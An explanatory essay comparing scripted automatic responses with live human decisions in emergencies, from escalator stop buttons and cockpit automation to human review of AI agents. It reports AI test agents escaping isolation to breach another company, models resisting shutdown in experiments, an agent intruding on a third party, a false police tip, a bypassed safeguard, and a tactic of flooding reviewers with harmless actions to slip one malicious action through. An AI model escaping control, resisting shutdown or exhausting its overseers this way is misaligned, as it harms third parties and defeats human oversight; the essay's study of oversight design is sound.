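# Scripted automated responses or live human decisions when an AI system must act or be stopped fast

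## What the choice is

When an emergency leaves only seconds or minutes to act, people can either choose a response beforehand and have a machine carry it out as soon as a stated condition occurs, or have a person on the spot assess the situation and decide. Escalators, chemical plants, railways and aircraft combine both approaches, and engineers have argued for decades about how much to rely on each. Artificial intelligence (AI) raises the question again because some AI systems have to act faster than people can follow, and because people sometimes have to stop an AI system that is acting fast.

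A death near Boston shows how live human decisions can fail even when a stop button is within reach. Shortly before five in the morning on February 27, 2026, Steven McCluskey, a 40-year-old carpenter, fell at the bottom of an escalator at Davis station in Somerville. The steps caught his clothes, and his shirt tightened around his throat. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a legal study of how societies halt dangerous systems, describes surveillance video of riders passing him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button beside them. Infobae's *Revelaron imágenes del trágico accidente donde un hombre murió atrapado* (2026) reports that more than a dozen people went by and that two of them briefly tried to help. The inspector on duty was busy with the checklist for opening the station. The first emergency call came roughly 18 minutes after the fall, according to Elevator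 World's *Fatal MBTA Escalator Accident Back in the News Amid Probe*, or about twenty, according to Perez. A transit employee stopped the escalator at 5:21. McCluskey died ten days later.

Few emergency decisions seem easier than this one. The danger was visible, pressing the button took no training, and nobody had to ask permission. In a statement reported in The Nightly's *Escalator accident*, the Massachusetts Bay Transportation Authority (MBTA), which runs the station, stressed afterwards that anyone may press the red button.

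People do sometimes press the button. In June 2026, according to the City of Cambridge's *Escalator Safety* (2026), passers-by stopped an escalator that had trapped someone by loose clothing, and rescuers freed the person unhurt. In July the Davis escalator caught a second rider. WHDH's *New video shows escalator injury at Davis Square T station* (2026) reported that the person just ahead hit the button. The victim, whom Axios (2026) described as a woman taken to hospital, had a hand injury. Perez gives the delay as about two minutes and notes that the MBTA had by then run a campaign reminding riders of the buttons. One rescue cannot show that the campaign worked. But the delay on the same escalator, with the same button, was about two minutes on one day and more than twenty on another, and anyone who relies on a person to act has to plan for both.

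### Deciding early and deciding late

A scripted response is an action fixed in advance that runs automatically when a stated condition, the trigger, occurs. Live judgement is a decision a person makes during the event, using the evidence available then. An escalator's stop button depends on live judgement, but escalators also have many scripted responses. The Oregon Elevator Safety Program's *Acceptance Inspection Checklist* (2005) includes a device at the comb plate, the toothed plate where the steps slide under the floor. It must cut the power by the time a horizontal push on either side of the plate reaches 1,780 newtons, roughly the weight of 180 kilograms. A Hong Kong Development Bureau guide explains that the comb device stops the escalator if foreign objects jam the gap. Other devices on the Oregon list cut the power if an ascending escalator starts to run backwards, or if something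 gets caught where the handrail enters its housing.

No safety device stopped the Davis escalator while McCluskey lay there. A shirt can presumably choke a man with much less force than it takes to trip a comb plate, and nobody had written a trigger for a man lying still at the bottom.

The trigger is also a human decision. Somebody chose that force, with time to run tests and hear objections but without knowing about the particular morning or the particular shirt. A rider at the bottom of the stairs can see what is happening but has almost no time to decide. Choosing between a scripted response and live judgement therefore means choosing when people should do their thinking, and whether they can better do without time or knowledge of the case.

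*Design of Human Interactions with Smart Machines* (Inagaki, 2005), a lecture on lessons from aircraft accidents, gives the standard reason for keeping people involved. Designers cannot foresee everything that will happen during a system's lifetime, so operators are there to handle what the designers missed. The lecture also describes a case that a designer could have foreseen. In 1995 a Boeing 757 was descending among mountains near Cali, Colombia, with its speed brakes extended, when a ground warning sounded. The pilot immediately pulled up and applied maximum thrust but did not retract the brakes, and the aircraft hit a mountain. Inagaki argues that an automatic mechanism could have prevented the crash by stowing the brakes whenever the pilot called for full thrust, since it is almost impossible to imagine wanting both together. An engineer can make that decision years in advance, but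 a pilot with seconds left may never think of the brakes, even after doing the most urgent thing correctly.

Scripts and people can both make two kinds of error. A miss is a real emergency in which the needed action comes too late or not at all. A false trip is a protective action taken when there was no emergency. False trips can also cause harm. For example, an emergency stop halts an escalator abruptly and can throw riders off their feet. Perez recounts that Washington's transit authority at first avoided publicising its stop buttons because it feared pranksters, and ordered prominent signs only after an escalator had strangled a rider.

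### Acting fast, and stopping something that acts fast

The choice between script and person comes up in two quite different settings, and advice that suits one can be wrong for the other.

In one of them, an AI system has to act on the world before a person could. The Straits Times' *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI*, a column from the Financial Times, takes its main example from war, where AI can cut the time between finding a target and striking it from hours to minutes or even seconds. If a rule requires people to make the final decision, they then have very little time to make it. In this situation, the people in charge broadly trust the system to pursue the right goal, but they have to decide how much it may do before someone approves.

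In the other setting, people have to stop an AI system that is misbehaving. The hard cases involve AI agents, which are systems that act through tools such as code, accounts or machines, with limited human involvement. Perez describes a range, from tools that only propose actions for someone to approve, through systems that hand control back when they meet the unexpected, to systems that run continuously unless a person intervenes. Systems of the last kind keep acting during any delay in stopping them.

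The two differ most in how far anyone can rely on the machine itself. As Perez points out, a train resists stopping only through its momentum, while a capable agent can model the mechanism meant to halt it and work around it. The agent can also corrupt the evidence people would use to decide whether to stop it. A script for stopping an agent therefore has to be kept where the agent cannot reach it, which is hardly a concern for an escalator's comb plate. There are also four kinds of stop, with different side effects.

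An incident in July 2026 had elements of both settings. OpenAI was testing its models' hacking abilities with reduced safeguards, using about 1,200 agents that it meant to keep isolated from one another. By Perez's account, the agents found a way to communicate and broke out onto the open internet, and 700 of them compromised the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. With AI agents helping it act fast, Hugging Face's security team detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from. OpenAI was best placed to shut the attacking agents down at the source, but it didn't trace the intrusion to its own test until four days later.

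### How much the machine does without asking

The labels "automatic" and "under human control" are too coarse for most real arrangements. The usual refinement is a ten-level scale that the engineer Thomas Sheridan published in 1992. Inagaki reproduces it with an extra level at 6.5, which he and two colleagues introduced in 1997.

| Level | What the computer does | The person's part |
|---|---|---|
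| 1 | Gives no help | Does everything |
| 2 | Lists all the options | Chooses and acts |
| 3 | Narrows the list to a few | Chooses and acts |
| 4 | Suggests one option | Takes the advice or not, and acts |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | Says yes or no |
| 6 | Carries it out after a set time unless the person vetoes it | Can say no in time |
| 6.5 | Gives notice of the action, then carries it out at once | Knows what is coming |
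| 7 | Acts, then always reports | Learns afterwards |
| 8 | Acts, and reports only if asked | Has to ask |
| 9 | Acts, and reports only if it selects to | May never learn |
| 10 | Decides and acts alone | None |

In emergencies, the relevant levels are 5 to 7. Silence blocks action at level 5 but allows it at level 6. Because level 5 requires someone's approval, the system fails to act in time if that person is absent, confused or slow. That can be acceptable when there is time to wait. The Financial Times column mentions reports that Amazon requires senior engineers to sign off on AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level colleagues, and a code change can usually wait an afternoon. Requiring approval works poorly for a collision warning in a car, which, as Inagaki notes, may come just a few seconds before the crash.

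At level 6 the action goes ahead unless someone cancels it during the veto period. The same absent or slow person now lets it through, and the risk moves towards a false trip. Inagaki's example is a system for combat aircraft that warns the pilot to pull up when the aircraft is about to hit the ground. If the pilot pulls up hard, the computer does nothing more, so it has only given advice, as at level 4. If the pilot does not respond, the computer takes control and pulls the aircraft up, which Inagaki rates as level 6. Taking control is sensible in this case because a pilot who fails to react to such a warning has probably not understood the danger.

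A veto is useful only if a person has time to use it. Response time runs from the first detectable sign of trouble until a person's action takes effect, so it includes noticing and understanding the problem as well as pressing the button. If the veto period is too short for that, a nominally level 6 arrangement works like level 6.5, where people get notice but no real chance to object. Approval at level 5 can also become a formality through automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. The column says that an illusion of human control can be more dangerous than a clear absence of control, and such an illusion would arise most easily at levels 5 and 6.

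At level 6.5, people can no longer veto the action but are still notified of it. Inagaki added this level because some emergency actions are indispensable and cannot wait, yet acting without warning can baffle the people in charge, which engineers call an automation surprise. In a 1994 test flight at Toulouse, the autopilot of an Airbus A330 changed mode just as the crew simulated an engine failure, and the pilots did not realise it. The autopilot kept trying to achieve a climb rate calculated for two working engines. The crew could see that something was wrong but could not work out what the autopilot was doing. By the time the captain disconnected it, the nose was more than 31 degrees up and it was too late to recover. Notice of the mode change might have given the crew a few seconds to understand what was happening.

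At level 7 the system acts and the person is informed only afterwards. This is less drastic when the action is a stop that a person has to undo. The comb-plate device in the Oregon checklist works roughly this way. It cuts the escalator's power without anyone's approval and must be reset by hand, so the decision to restart goes to a person who has had time to look. Perez likewise thinks the safest design is sometimes a machine that stops itself and only then calls someone.

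A level of automation describes one task at one moment, so a whole machine rarely has a single level. The collision-avoidance system in airliners detects nearby aircraft and assesses the threat without the pilots' help, but it only advises them to climb or descend. The level can also change during an event. In Inagaki's analysis of an engine failure during takeoff, authority should pass from pilot to computer as the aircraft nears its decision speed.

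### A fixed rule, or a model that chooses

Sheridan's scale covers who approves, who acts and who is informed. It does not cover how the computer selects its action, which matters a great deal for AI systems.

In a process plant such as a refinery, when a sensor reading crosses a threshold, the control logic closes valves and brings the plant to a safe state, the condition in which a stopped system does least harm. Engineers set the threshold and the sequence beforehand, so anyone with the documents can read the rule, dispute it, and test whether the valves close. This is a fully scripted response. An AI model that assesses the same situation and picks its own response is equally automatic, and may sit at the same level of the scale, but nobody has written down what it will do. It chooses during the event, as a person would. An accountable person can still set pre-authorised limits beforehand,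 the bounds within which the model may act without human approval.

Knowing a scripted response in advance is less of an advantage than it may appear. The Toulouse autopilot was following its programmed logic and its crew were still lost, so the people relying on a rule may not understand it in the moment, even if its engineers do. Software rules can also be changed without their owners' knowledge. Perez recounts that in 2017 investigators at a Saudi petrochemical plant found malware built to reprogram the safety controllers, and that they found it only because it had accidentally shut the plant down.

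The model can respond to things that no designer listed. A camera with an image-recognition model could in principle detect a man lying at the foot of an escalator, which a force gauge cannot do. It might also stop the escalator for a dropped coat. Its owners could measure its error rate on thousands of recordings and still not know how it would respond to the next one.

A single safeguard can combine a scripted action with a case-by-case judgment about when to take it. When the AI company Anthropic released its model Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, classifiers (models that sort requests by type) diverted requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. The action was fixed, but the trigger was a model's assessment of each request, so people knew exactly what the safeguard would do once triggered but much less about when it would be triggered. Within days, the US government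 was citing a demonstrated way of getting past the safeguards.

A developer who writes "stop if told to stop" into an AI agent's standing instructions has not scripted its response. Perez describes an instruction, however firmly phrased, as "only another consideration the model weighs." In experiments by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, which Perez cites, most models became more likely to resist shutdown when the command to allow it moved from the user's message into the standing instructions, where developers would expect it to carry more weight. The scenarios were artificial, and Perez warns that they do not show how common such resistance is in ordinary use, but they are reason enough not to count an instruction as a scripted response. A model's output has no effect until an ordinary program executes it, and that program can contain a real script. If the program revokes an agent's password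 after a set number of deletions, it will do so whatever the model writes, provided the agent cannot alter the program.

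## Measure the time available and the time a person needs

Whether a task needs a script depends first on how a person's response time compares with the time available. That time runs from the first detectable sign of trouble to the last moment when acting still helps. If the person's response takes longer, even a correct decision comes too late and counts as a miss.

Response time has six parts: detecting the sign, waiting until a person is free, understanding what is happening, deciding, acting, and waiting for the action to take effect. Pressing a button takes a second, but a valve still has to close or an aircraft has to climb. Training and better displays mostly speed up understanding and deciding, so they do little for an alert that nobody has opened.

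In *Machine Speed is a lie*, a September 2026 essay on his MalwareTech site, Marcus Hutchins, the security researcher who halted the WannaCry ransomware worm in 2017, traces these delays through a typical company. Software raises an alert, an analyst checks whether it is real, somebody declares an incident, and other departments discuss it before anyone removes the intruder. This can take days. In many companies the team that watches the alerts has no power to remove the intruder, so a faster analyst only passes the case sooner to people who are not ready to act.

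### How long the windows are

Inagaki gives typical windows for aviation and driving, and CrowdStrike (2026), a security company, gives one for intrusions into company networks.

| Emergency | Time window | What people must do in it |
|---|---|---|
| Two aircraft on course to collide | 15 to 35 seconds | Respond within 5 seconds |
| Aircraft heading for high ground | 20 to 30 seconds from the warning | Pull up |
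| Car about to crash | A few seconds | Brake or steer |
| Intruder in a company network, 2025 | 29 minutes on average, 27 seconds at the fastest | Isolate the intruder before it spreads |

When a collision advisory sounds in the cockpit, someone is already at the controls and the system has picked the manoeuvre, so the alarm doesn't wait in a queue and the pilot has little to work out. The pilot still has only five seconds to respond, because the aircraft needs the remaining time to change its path. The arrangement also depends on crews obeying the advisory, and at Überlingen in 2002 one crew did the opposite. Inagaki warns against expecting the same performance from private drivers, who have far less training and less time to respond to a warning.

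For networks, CrowdStrike measures breakout time, the period between an intruder's first access and the move to another machine. The 2025 average was 65% faster than the year before, which implies about 48 minutes in 2024. In August, CrowdStrike (2026) described a faster, more recent case in which a gang went from taking over an account to stealing data in under five minutes. Breakout time only approximates the window for a useful response. Containing an intruder who has reached ten machines is still better than doing nothing, so the window stays open after the first spread. It may also open late, if the company's tools cannot detect the break-in itself.

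Defenders also have some time before an intrusion, between the publication of working attack code for a software flaw and the code's use. In the first half of 2026, 88% of the attacks on such flaws that CrowdStrike observed came within 48 hours of the code's release. A person can approve a repair in that time if the approval does not have to wait for a weekly meeting.

### Why the average misleads

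Suppose an emergency allows ten minutes for a response. One team always responds in eight minutes. Another responds in one minute nine times out of ten and in an hour the tenth time. The second team has the better average, 6.9 minutes, but it responds too late in one emergency out of ten, while the first team is always in time.

Slow responses often have ordinary causes. At Davis station the inspector was busy with a checklist. An alert can also arrive at night, or while people are handling another one. Large emergencies probably make slow responses more likely, since they set off many alarms at once and occupy the people who would answer them.

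The time available varies too. Hutchins says a company must get from first alert to containment in under 29 minutes, because a slower response fails against the average attacker. But a team that reliably took 28 minutes would still lose to every intruder faster than that, and these may well be the majority, because a few very slow intrusions can raise the average. The useful number is the share of events in which the response takes longer than the time available, and estimating it requires the full distributions of both times.

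When nuclear engineers analyse whether a plant would survive an accident such as a burst pipe, they assume that operators do nothing for an initial period, so automatic systems alone must keep the reactor safe for that long. Thirty minutes is a common figure for actions from the control room, though rules differ between countries and designs, and the period is usually longer for work out in the plant. Operators may still act sooner, but designers can't rely on it. The rule gives the crew time to diagnose a confusing accident before the plant needs them, but it requires more automatic equipment, which can itself fail or trip falsely. A company that applied a thirty-minute rule to its network would have to assume that nobody contains an average intruder before the intruder first spreads.

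### Waiting for a free person

Planners can estimate before an emergency how long human review will take. Suppose one person reviews requests from AI agents, such as permission to change a database, and can clear 30 an hour, or one every two minutes. In the simplest queueing model, the average time per request, including the wait and the review, is one hour divided by the difference between the number of requests the person can clear per hour and the number that arrive per hour. If 20 requests arrive per hour, the difference is 10, so each takes six minutes on average.

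| Requests per hour | Share of capacity in use | Average time per request | Requests that take over 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 33% | 3 minutes | 4% |
| 20 | 67% | 6 minutes | 19% |
| 28 | 93% | 30 minutes | 72% |
| 29 | 97% | 60 minutes | 85% |

Going from 20 to 28 requests an hour adds 40% to the workload and makes the average request take five times as long. One more request an hour doubles that time, and at 30 the queue grows without limit. Even at 20, almost one request in five takes longer than ten minutes, so a manager who compared the six-minute average with a ten-minute window would wrongly conclude that the process was fast enough.

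The model assumes a single reviewer who takes requests in order of arrival. Requests arrive independently at a steady average rate, review times vary at random with many short ones and a few long ones, and no request drops out. Real queues break these assumptions, so delays can be shorter or longer than the model predicts. If every review took exactly two minutes, the waiting time would halve, and the average delay at 28 requests an hour would be 16 minutes. The figures are also long-run averages, and a reviewer who started with no backlog at 29 requests an hour would need days of unbroken work before the delay came near an hour. Delays can be longer than predicted because requests often come in bursts and reviewers get tired, which the model ignores.

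At 28 requests an hour, adding a second reviewer who shares the same line cuts the average time from 30 minutes to under three, a much larger drop than doubling the capacity might suggest. Each reviewer would then be idle more than half the time, and a manager looking for savings would notice the idle time before the shorter delay.

AI agents are adding to these queues. CrowdStrike's August press release says that suspicious events triggered by AI agents, which its threat hunters must examine, grew 2.5 times as fast as those triggered by people. The accompanying post by CrowdStrike (2026) says instead that agents trigger 2.5 times as many as people do. On either claim, the work is growing. Some of it comes from legitimate agents, which makes the malicious ones harder to pick out. No staffing plan covers the extreme cases. In one campaign, criminals abusing access to AI models sent nearly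 200,000 requests in two minutes. A reviewer clearing 30 an hour would need about nine months of round-the-clock work to read them. Security firms can also run out of capacity. TechRadar's *'We are too busy currently'* relays a Reuters report that client requests had overwhelmed security firms during a wave of AI-assisted attacks, and that one gang was too busy to deal with a victim who wanted to pay.

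### The dispute over machine speed

In cybersecurity, many executives have concluded that people can no longer act in the time available. At a panel in March, reported in IT Brew's *Will humans always be in the loop?* (2026), Francis deSouza of Google Cloud told the RSAC security conference that a person in the loop is "just too slow when you have an agentic attack." Emma Smith, Vodafone's security chief, argued more from scale and reliability, saying her company relies least on controls that depend on human behaviour. PayPal's security chief, Shaun Khalfan, said it had already taken people out of some cases where confidence was high. David Boda of Nationwide Building Society disagreed, saying he would not let an AI agent lead his defence today. DeSouza runs a business that sells security products, so his view needs support from someone who does not sell them.

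Hutchins calls the whole idea marketing and argues that fast attacks are old. His best example is SQL Slammer, a 2003 worm that spread without AI. It doubled the number of infected machines every 8.5 seconds, so each minute of delay early in its spread multiplied them by more than 100. Average breakout times were also falling before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, and CrowdStrike concedes that the time attackers take to exploit software flaws was shrinking before frontier AI models.

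Hutchins's stronger argument is that speeding up one step doesn't shorten the others. If checking an alert takes ten minutes and removing the intruder takes another thirty, an AI system that checks alerts instantly cuts the response from 40 minutes to 30, which is still too slow for the 29-minute average. He would shorten the slow steps directly. An opinion piece in The Cipher Brief makes a similar argument about military decisions. AI can cut the time spent observing and interpreting to almost nothing, but the cycle runs at human speed while a person decides, so the piece favours automating some cyber defence.

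Hutchins's claim that AI-automated attacks were "still extremely rare" is now out of date. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) describes a November 24 report by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) of "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Organisations in several sectors had reported incidents involving agent software originally built for authorised security testing. One such tool, Artex, was reportedly used to breach the European Commission in October. Hutchins had also argued that AI attacks cost too much, putting a successful compromise with Anthropic's Mythos Preview at $8,000 to $42,000, but the NCSC found attackers using cheap open models or illegal resellers instead.

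The agency gave no count, so AI-assisted attacks may still be a small share of the total. The closest figure comes from Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools*, which reports that the cybersecurity intelligence firm Infrawatch found such software running on 8,105 hosts. Some of those may belong to legitimate testers.

However, the NCSC's findings support Hutchins on defence. The agency said the weaknesses under attack were not new and that good basic practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen. Its technology chief for architecture, David Chismon, had also warned that autonomous AI defences were not yet mature enough to rely on.

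Hutchins and deSouza agree that people are too slow to approve the first act of containment, but Hutchins would replace them with a fixed rule that most companies already have and have not switched on. For types of alert that are rarely false, such as those for theft of stored passwords, he would have the software immediately cut the machine off from the network and the internet and lock the account, because a company can reconnect a machine later but cannot undo a ransom attack. This response is a hold, a reversible scripted action that gives a person time to decide.

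### Making the window longer

When a person can't respond within the window, people can also lengthen the window. For an AI agent that can do a little harm with each action, the window is roughly the damage its owners can tolerate divided by the speed at which the agent causes it. If they can tolerate losing 300 files, an agent that deletes 100 files a second reaches that limit in three seconds. If a separate program caps it at ten deletions a minute, it takes half an hour, long enough for a person to notice and step in. The cap has to cover everything the agent can use. The NCSC advises companies to limit the rate of requests from each account, access token and session, and also to slow the creation of new accounts, since an attacker could get around the limits by opening more accounts.

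Segmentation, which divides a network into parts that cannot freely reach one another, also slows an intruder. Hutchins points out that most office computers rarely need to connect to each other directly. If firewalls block that traffic and every machine has its own administrator password, an intruder who steals one password cannot use it to log in to the other machines. The extra steps take time, and each gives the defenders another chance to notice the intrusion.

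An earlier alarm also gives people more time to decide. The aircraft system that warns of high ground 20 to 30 seconds ahead first issues a caution 40 to 60 seconds ahead, roughly doubling the crew's time to think. For networks, the NCSC recommends tripwires, such as fake credentials placed where no legitimate user would go. They reveal an intruder early and use up an attacking agent's time and limited number of attempts.

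These measures all have drawbacks. Rate limits slow honest users, and an earlier alarm usually relies on weaker evidence, so it is more often false. Tripwires avoid most false alarms because almost nobody has an innocent reason to touch one. The Cipher Brief piece adds that slowing a system, or narrowing what it may do, can give a human reviewer a real chance to check its work. If the reviewer has no such chance, it argues, the honest course is to treat the decision as autonomous and design the controls accordingly.

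### When detection takes longest

Having more time to respond does not help if nobody notices that a response is needed. On July 18, 2026, Anthropic was running an automated test in which its model Claude Haiku 4.5 made up example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carried them out. *Anthropic’s Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that the model reached a Philadelphia police site for unsolved murders and filled in its form, indicating that it might have information about a killing. According to *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (Khaleej Times, 2026), Anthropic discovered the submission on September 28, 72 days later, and told the police on October 7. After the discovery, it shut down the testing process and added a validation step for future tests.

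A person with a stop button could have prevented the tip only in the moments before the model submitted the form. After that, the time left to intervene depended on how soon a detective might act on it. Luckily for the police, the tip stayed in the site's records marked as spam and never reached investigators. Faster decisions by Anthropic's staff would have made little difference, since detection took 72 of the 81 days before the police heard about it. The department called the delay unacceptable.

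Detection took even longer in another Anthropic case. SecurityWeek reports that an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into a third party's system during a security evaluation in January 2026. Anthropic later searched about 141,000 transcripts for such incidents but missed a separate batch, which it found only in August while gathering material for METR, an outside organisation investigating the incidents. A scan of that batch revealed the break-in, evidence of which had been in Anthropic's records for about seven months. After the false tip, the company turned off Claude's internet access in all internal testing until it can confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

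## Find out how well people decide under pressure

A person who can act in time may still make the wrong decision. How often that happens depends heavily on the practice they have had and on what the machine was doing for them beforehand.

### Where expert intuition is reliable

In the 1980s the psychologist Gary Klein and his colleagues interviewed 26 experienced fire commanders about 156 decisions they had made at fires. In more than 80% of the decisions, the commanders recognised the situation as a familiar type and thought of a suitable action straight away, rather than comparing at least two options as Klein had expected. They then imagined carrying out the action and looked for another only if they foresaw a problem, which was fast enough to work during a fire.

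The best argument for live judgement is that experts can also notice when a situation doesn't fit what they expect. In one of Klein's best-known cases, a lieutenant led his crew into a house to put out what looked like a small kitchen fire. Water had little effect, the living room was too hot, and the fire was oddly quiet. He couldn't say what was wrong, but he ordered everyone out, and the floor collapsed soon afterwards. The fire was in a basement he hadn't known about. No one had written a rule for that combination of signs, just as no rule called for the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov to treat a 1983 missile warning as false.

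Klein's evidence comes from interviews, so it doesn't measure how often commanders were right, and they may remember their good hunches better than their bad ones. Daniel Kahneman, who had spent his career documenting errors of intuition, worked with Klein to find out when each of them was right. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they agreed that intuition can be trusted only when the situation offers cues that reliably indicate what will happen next and the person has had long practice with prompt feedback. Firefighting mostly meets both requirements and stock picking meets neither. Stock pickers can still feel confident, so Kahneman and Klein warned against treating confidence as a sign of accuracy.

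People who supervise AI agents seldom get that kind of practice. Serious emergencies are rare, and someone who approves a harmful action may not hear about it for months, if ever. Anthropic took 72 days to discover the false murder tip, too long for anyone to learn from the mistake the way a firefighter learns from a flare-up.

### What supervising a machine does to people

Automation usually takes over the routine work and leaves a person to watch for failures. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that people do this job badly. Even highly motivated people lose attention after about half an hour of watching something on which very little happens. They also lose the manual skills they no longer use, which they will need most when the automation fails.

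People are more likely to miss something simply because it is rare. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked volunteers to search cluttered pictures for particular objects. The volunteers missed 7% of the targets when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Later work suggests this is largely because people become readier to answer "nothing there", which also means they raise fewer false alarms. A low false-trip rate may therefore partly reflect a reluctance to act.

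Engineers call it "complacency" when people check an automatic system less than they should. Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh studied it in 1993 with a simulated flying task. Volunteers steered and managed fuel by hand while an automatic system monitored the engine gauges, and they had to step in whenever that system missed a fault. They caught far fewer of its failures when its reliability stayed constant than when it changed. When monitoring the gauges was their only task, they caught most of the failures. Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed such research in 2010 and concluded that experts are susceptible too, and that simple practice or instructions do not solve the problem.

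Better automation can make people worse at handling its failures. In 2007 Nathan Bailey and Mark Scerbo found that people caught a smaller share of a system's failures as it became more reliable. In 2014 Linda Onnasch and colleagues pooled 18 experiments and found that automating more of the work improved people's routine performance but worsened their performance when the automation failed.

A more reliable system can be safer even if its supervisor catches a smaller share of its failures. Suppose a system fails 10 times in 1,000 cases and its supervisor catches seven of the failures, so three get through. A better system fails twice, and the supervisor, who has grown used to success, catches one, so only one gets through. But a planner who assumed that the supervisor would still catch 70% would have predicted 0.6 failures getting through per 1,000 cases, and such a planner overrates the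 supervisor more as the machine improves.

A supervisor who notices a failure may not understand it. Situation awareness means perceiving what is going on, understanding it and anticipating what comes next. In 1995 Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris gave volunteers a navigation task with advice from a computer, then made the computer fail. People who had left the whole decision to the computer took longer than the others to decide on their own. They had noticed the basic facts as well as the others but understood them less well. Drivers who must suddenly take over from an automated car face the same difficulty.

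### AI advice against the clock

Automation bias can lead people to miss a problem because the machine did not flag it, or to follow the machine when it is wrong. Time pressure plausibly makes both more likely, because checking takes time. *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* (Hua, Hancock and Carragher, 2025) tested this on 129 people, who judged whether two photographs showed the same person. The photographs disappeared after two, five or ten seconds. Participants first answered alone, then saw a simulated face-recognition system's answer and answered again. They knew the system was right 92.3% of the time.

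| Viewing time | Person alone | AI alone | Person with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 62.8% | 92.3% | 77.6% |
| 5 seconds | 65.5% | 92.3% | 79.3% |
| 10 seconds | 67.6% | 92.3% | 79.8% |

The figures for the person alone follow from the averages that Hua and colleagues report. People without a time limit usually answer in five or six seconds, so the ten-second limit put little pressure on them. Guessing would give 50% accuracy.

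The shortest viewing time lowered people's accuracy by about five percentage points when they worked alone and about two when they had the AI's help. But at every speed the pair did worse than the AI alone, because people overruled many of its correct answers. They also did little to catch its mistakes. Of the 774 times the AI was wrong, they abandoned a correct answer to agree with it 138 times. They switched 33% of the time when they had been guessing and 6.7% of the time when they had been sure. More time pressure did not significantly increase the number of AI errors they accepted, but the AI made only two errors at each speed, too few to tell whether time pressure has an effect.

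For this task, acting on the AI's answer automatically would have been more accurate than asking a person to confirm it. The participants were untrained, though, and had only the photographs the AI had, whereas a border guard can also question the traveller. Human review is worth more when the reviewer has evidence that the AI lacks and enough time to use it.

The benefit was less clear with experts. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, had 28 pathology professionals estimate the percentage of tumour cells in images of tissue, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI. In each round, they judged half the images against a ten-second countdown. The AI was highly accurate on about half the images and made substantial errors on the rest. Working alone, the participants had an average error of 13.6 percentage points without the countdown and 15.3 with it.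 With the AI, their average error was 11.7 points without the countdown and 12.2 with it. Some of the improvement may have come from practice, because the AI round always came second.

An average error can hide the mistakes that matter. One genetic test needs at least 25% tumour cells, so Rosbach and colleagues also counted how often the AI's advice moved an expert's estimate across that threshold. The advice corrected a wrong answer 29 times and made a right answer wrong 38 times, about 7% of the 560 assessments. On this count it did slightly more harm than good, even though the average estimate improved. The countdown did not make the AI's advice turn right answers wrong more often, but the average error in those cases was 27.8 points with the countdown and 19.4 without it. More experienced participants relied less on the AI.

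AI help does not necessarily make people faster either. In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), an experiment on time-critical medical events, the type of AI support affected the accuracy of people's diagnoses but not how long they took.

### Why more requests can mean less safety

The people in those experiments were answering questions in a short session. Someone who supervises an AI agent may have to approve its actions all day, and can start approving them without reading them, which researchers call approval fatigue. The usual safeguard is a program called a guard, which lets an agent's safe actions run and sends the risky ones to a person. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) uses a simple model to show how sending more actions to a person could be less safe.

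The model's reviewer catches every dangerous action until the number of reviews reaches a fixed capacity. After that, the chance of catching one falls by two percentage points with each further review, to a minimum of 20%. A reviewer with a capacity of 25 has a 60% chance of catching a dangerous action at the 45th review and a 20% chance from the 65th on. If the guard sends too few actions for review, dangerous ones run unseen, but sending too many wears out the reviewer. Turan ran the model on 125 deliberately difficult actions by coding agents, such as deleting files or deploying software.

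| Reviewer's capacity | Safest share of actions to send | Danger that gets through at that share | Danger that gets through if the guard sends everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 reviews | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 reviews | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 reviews | 72% | 22% | 39% |

An attacker could exploit the reviewer's limited capacity by hiding one malicious action behind many harmless ones. If the attacker adds 50 harmless actions and the guard sends 88% of them to a reviewer with a capacity of 25, the reviewer gets about 44 requests before the malicious one, and the attack succeeds 40% of the time. If the guard sends only 26%, the reviewer gets 13 requests first and catches the malicious action. The attacker can still win by adding more harmless actions, with the success rate starting to climb after about 100.

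No human reviewer took part in any of this. Turan chose the shape of the decline and acknowledges that the result follows from it. The model also gives the reviewer no breaks, during which a person would presumably recover. To measure how far reviewers agree, Turan had three versions of a language model, told to be cautious, pragmatic or strict about compliance, sort the 125 actions by risk. Their agreement (Fleiss' kappa) was 0.52, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. The pragmatic version called 87 actions safe and the cautious one 45. Turan alone decided the reference answers, and if people disagree as much as these versions did, a reviewer can be marked as missing a danger that another reasonable reviewer would not have called one.

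*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a study in which 1,053 paid testers worked with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which asked permission for each command. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated screening model blocked 89% of the same commands, however long the session.

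Fatigue explains only part of this. Turan's reviewer starts by catching everything, while Anthropic's testers missed about five in six dangerous commands before they had much time to tire. Sending them fewer requests might have kept their catch rate near 17%, which is still poor. The testers had no code of their own at stake, so developers working on their own projects might do better. Anthropic also sells the product that came out ahead. Its test used only dangerous commands, so a guard that blocked everything would have scored 100%, and the results can't show how often a guard stops safe commands.

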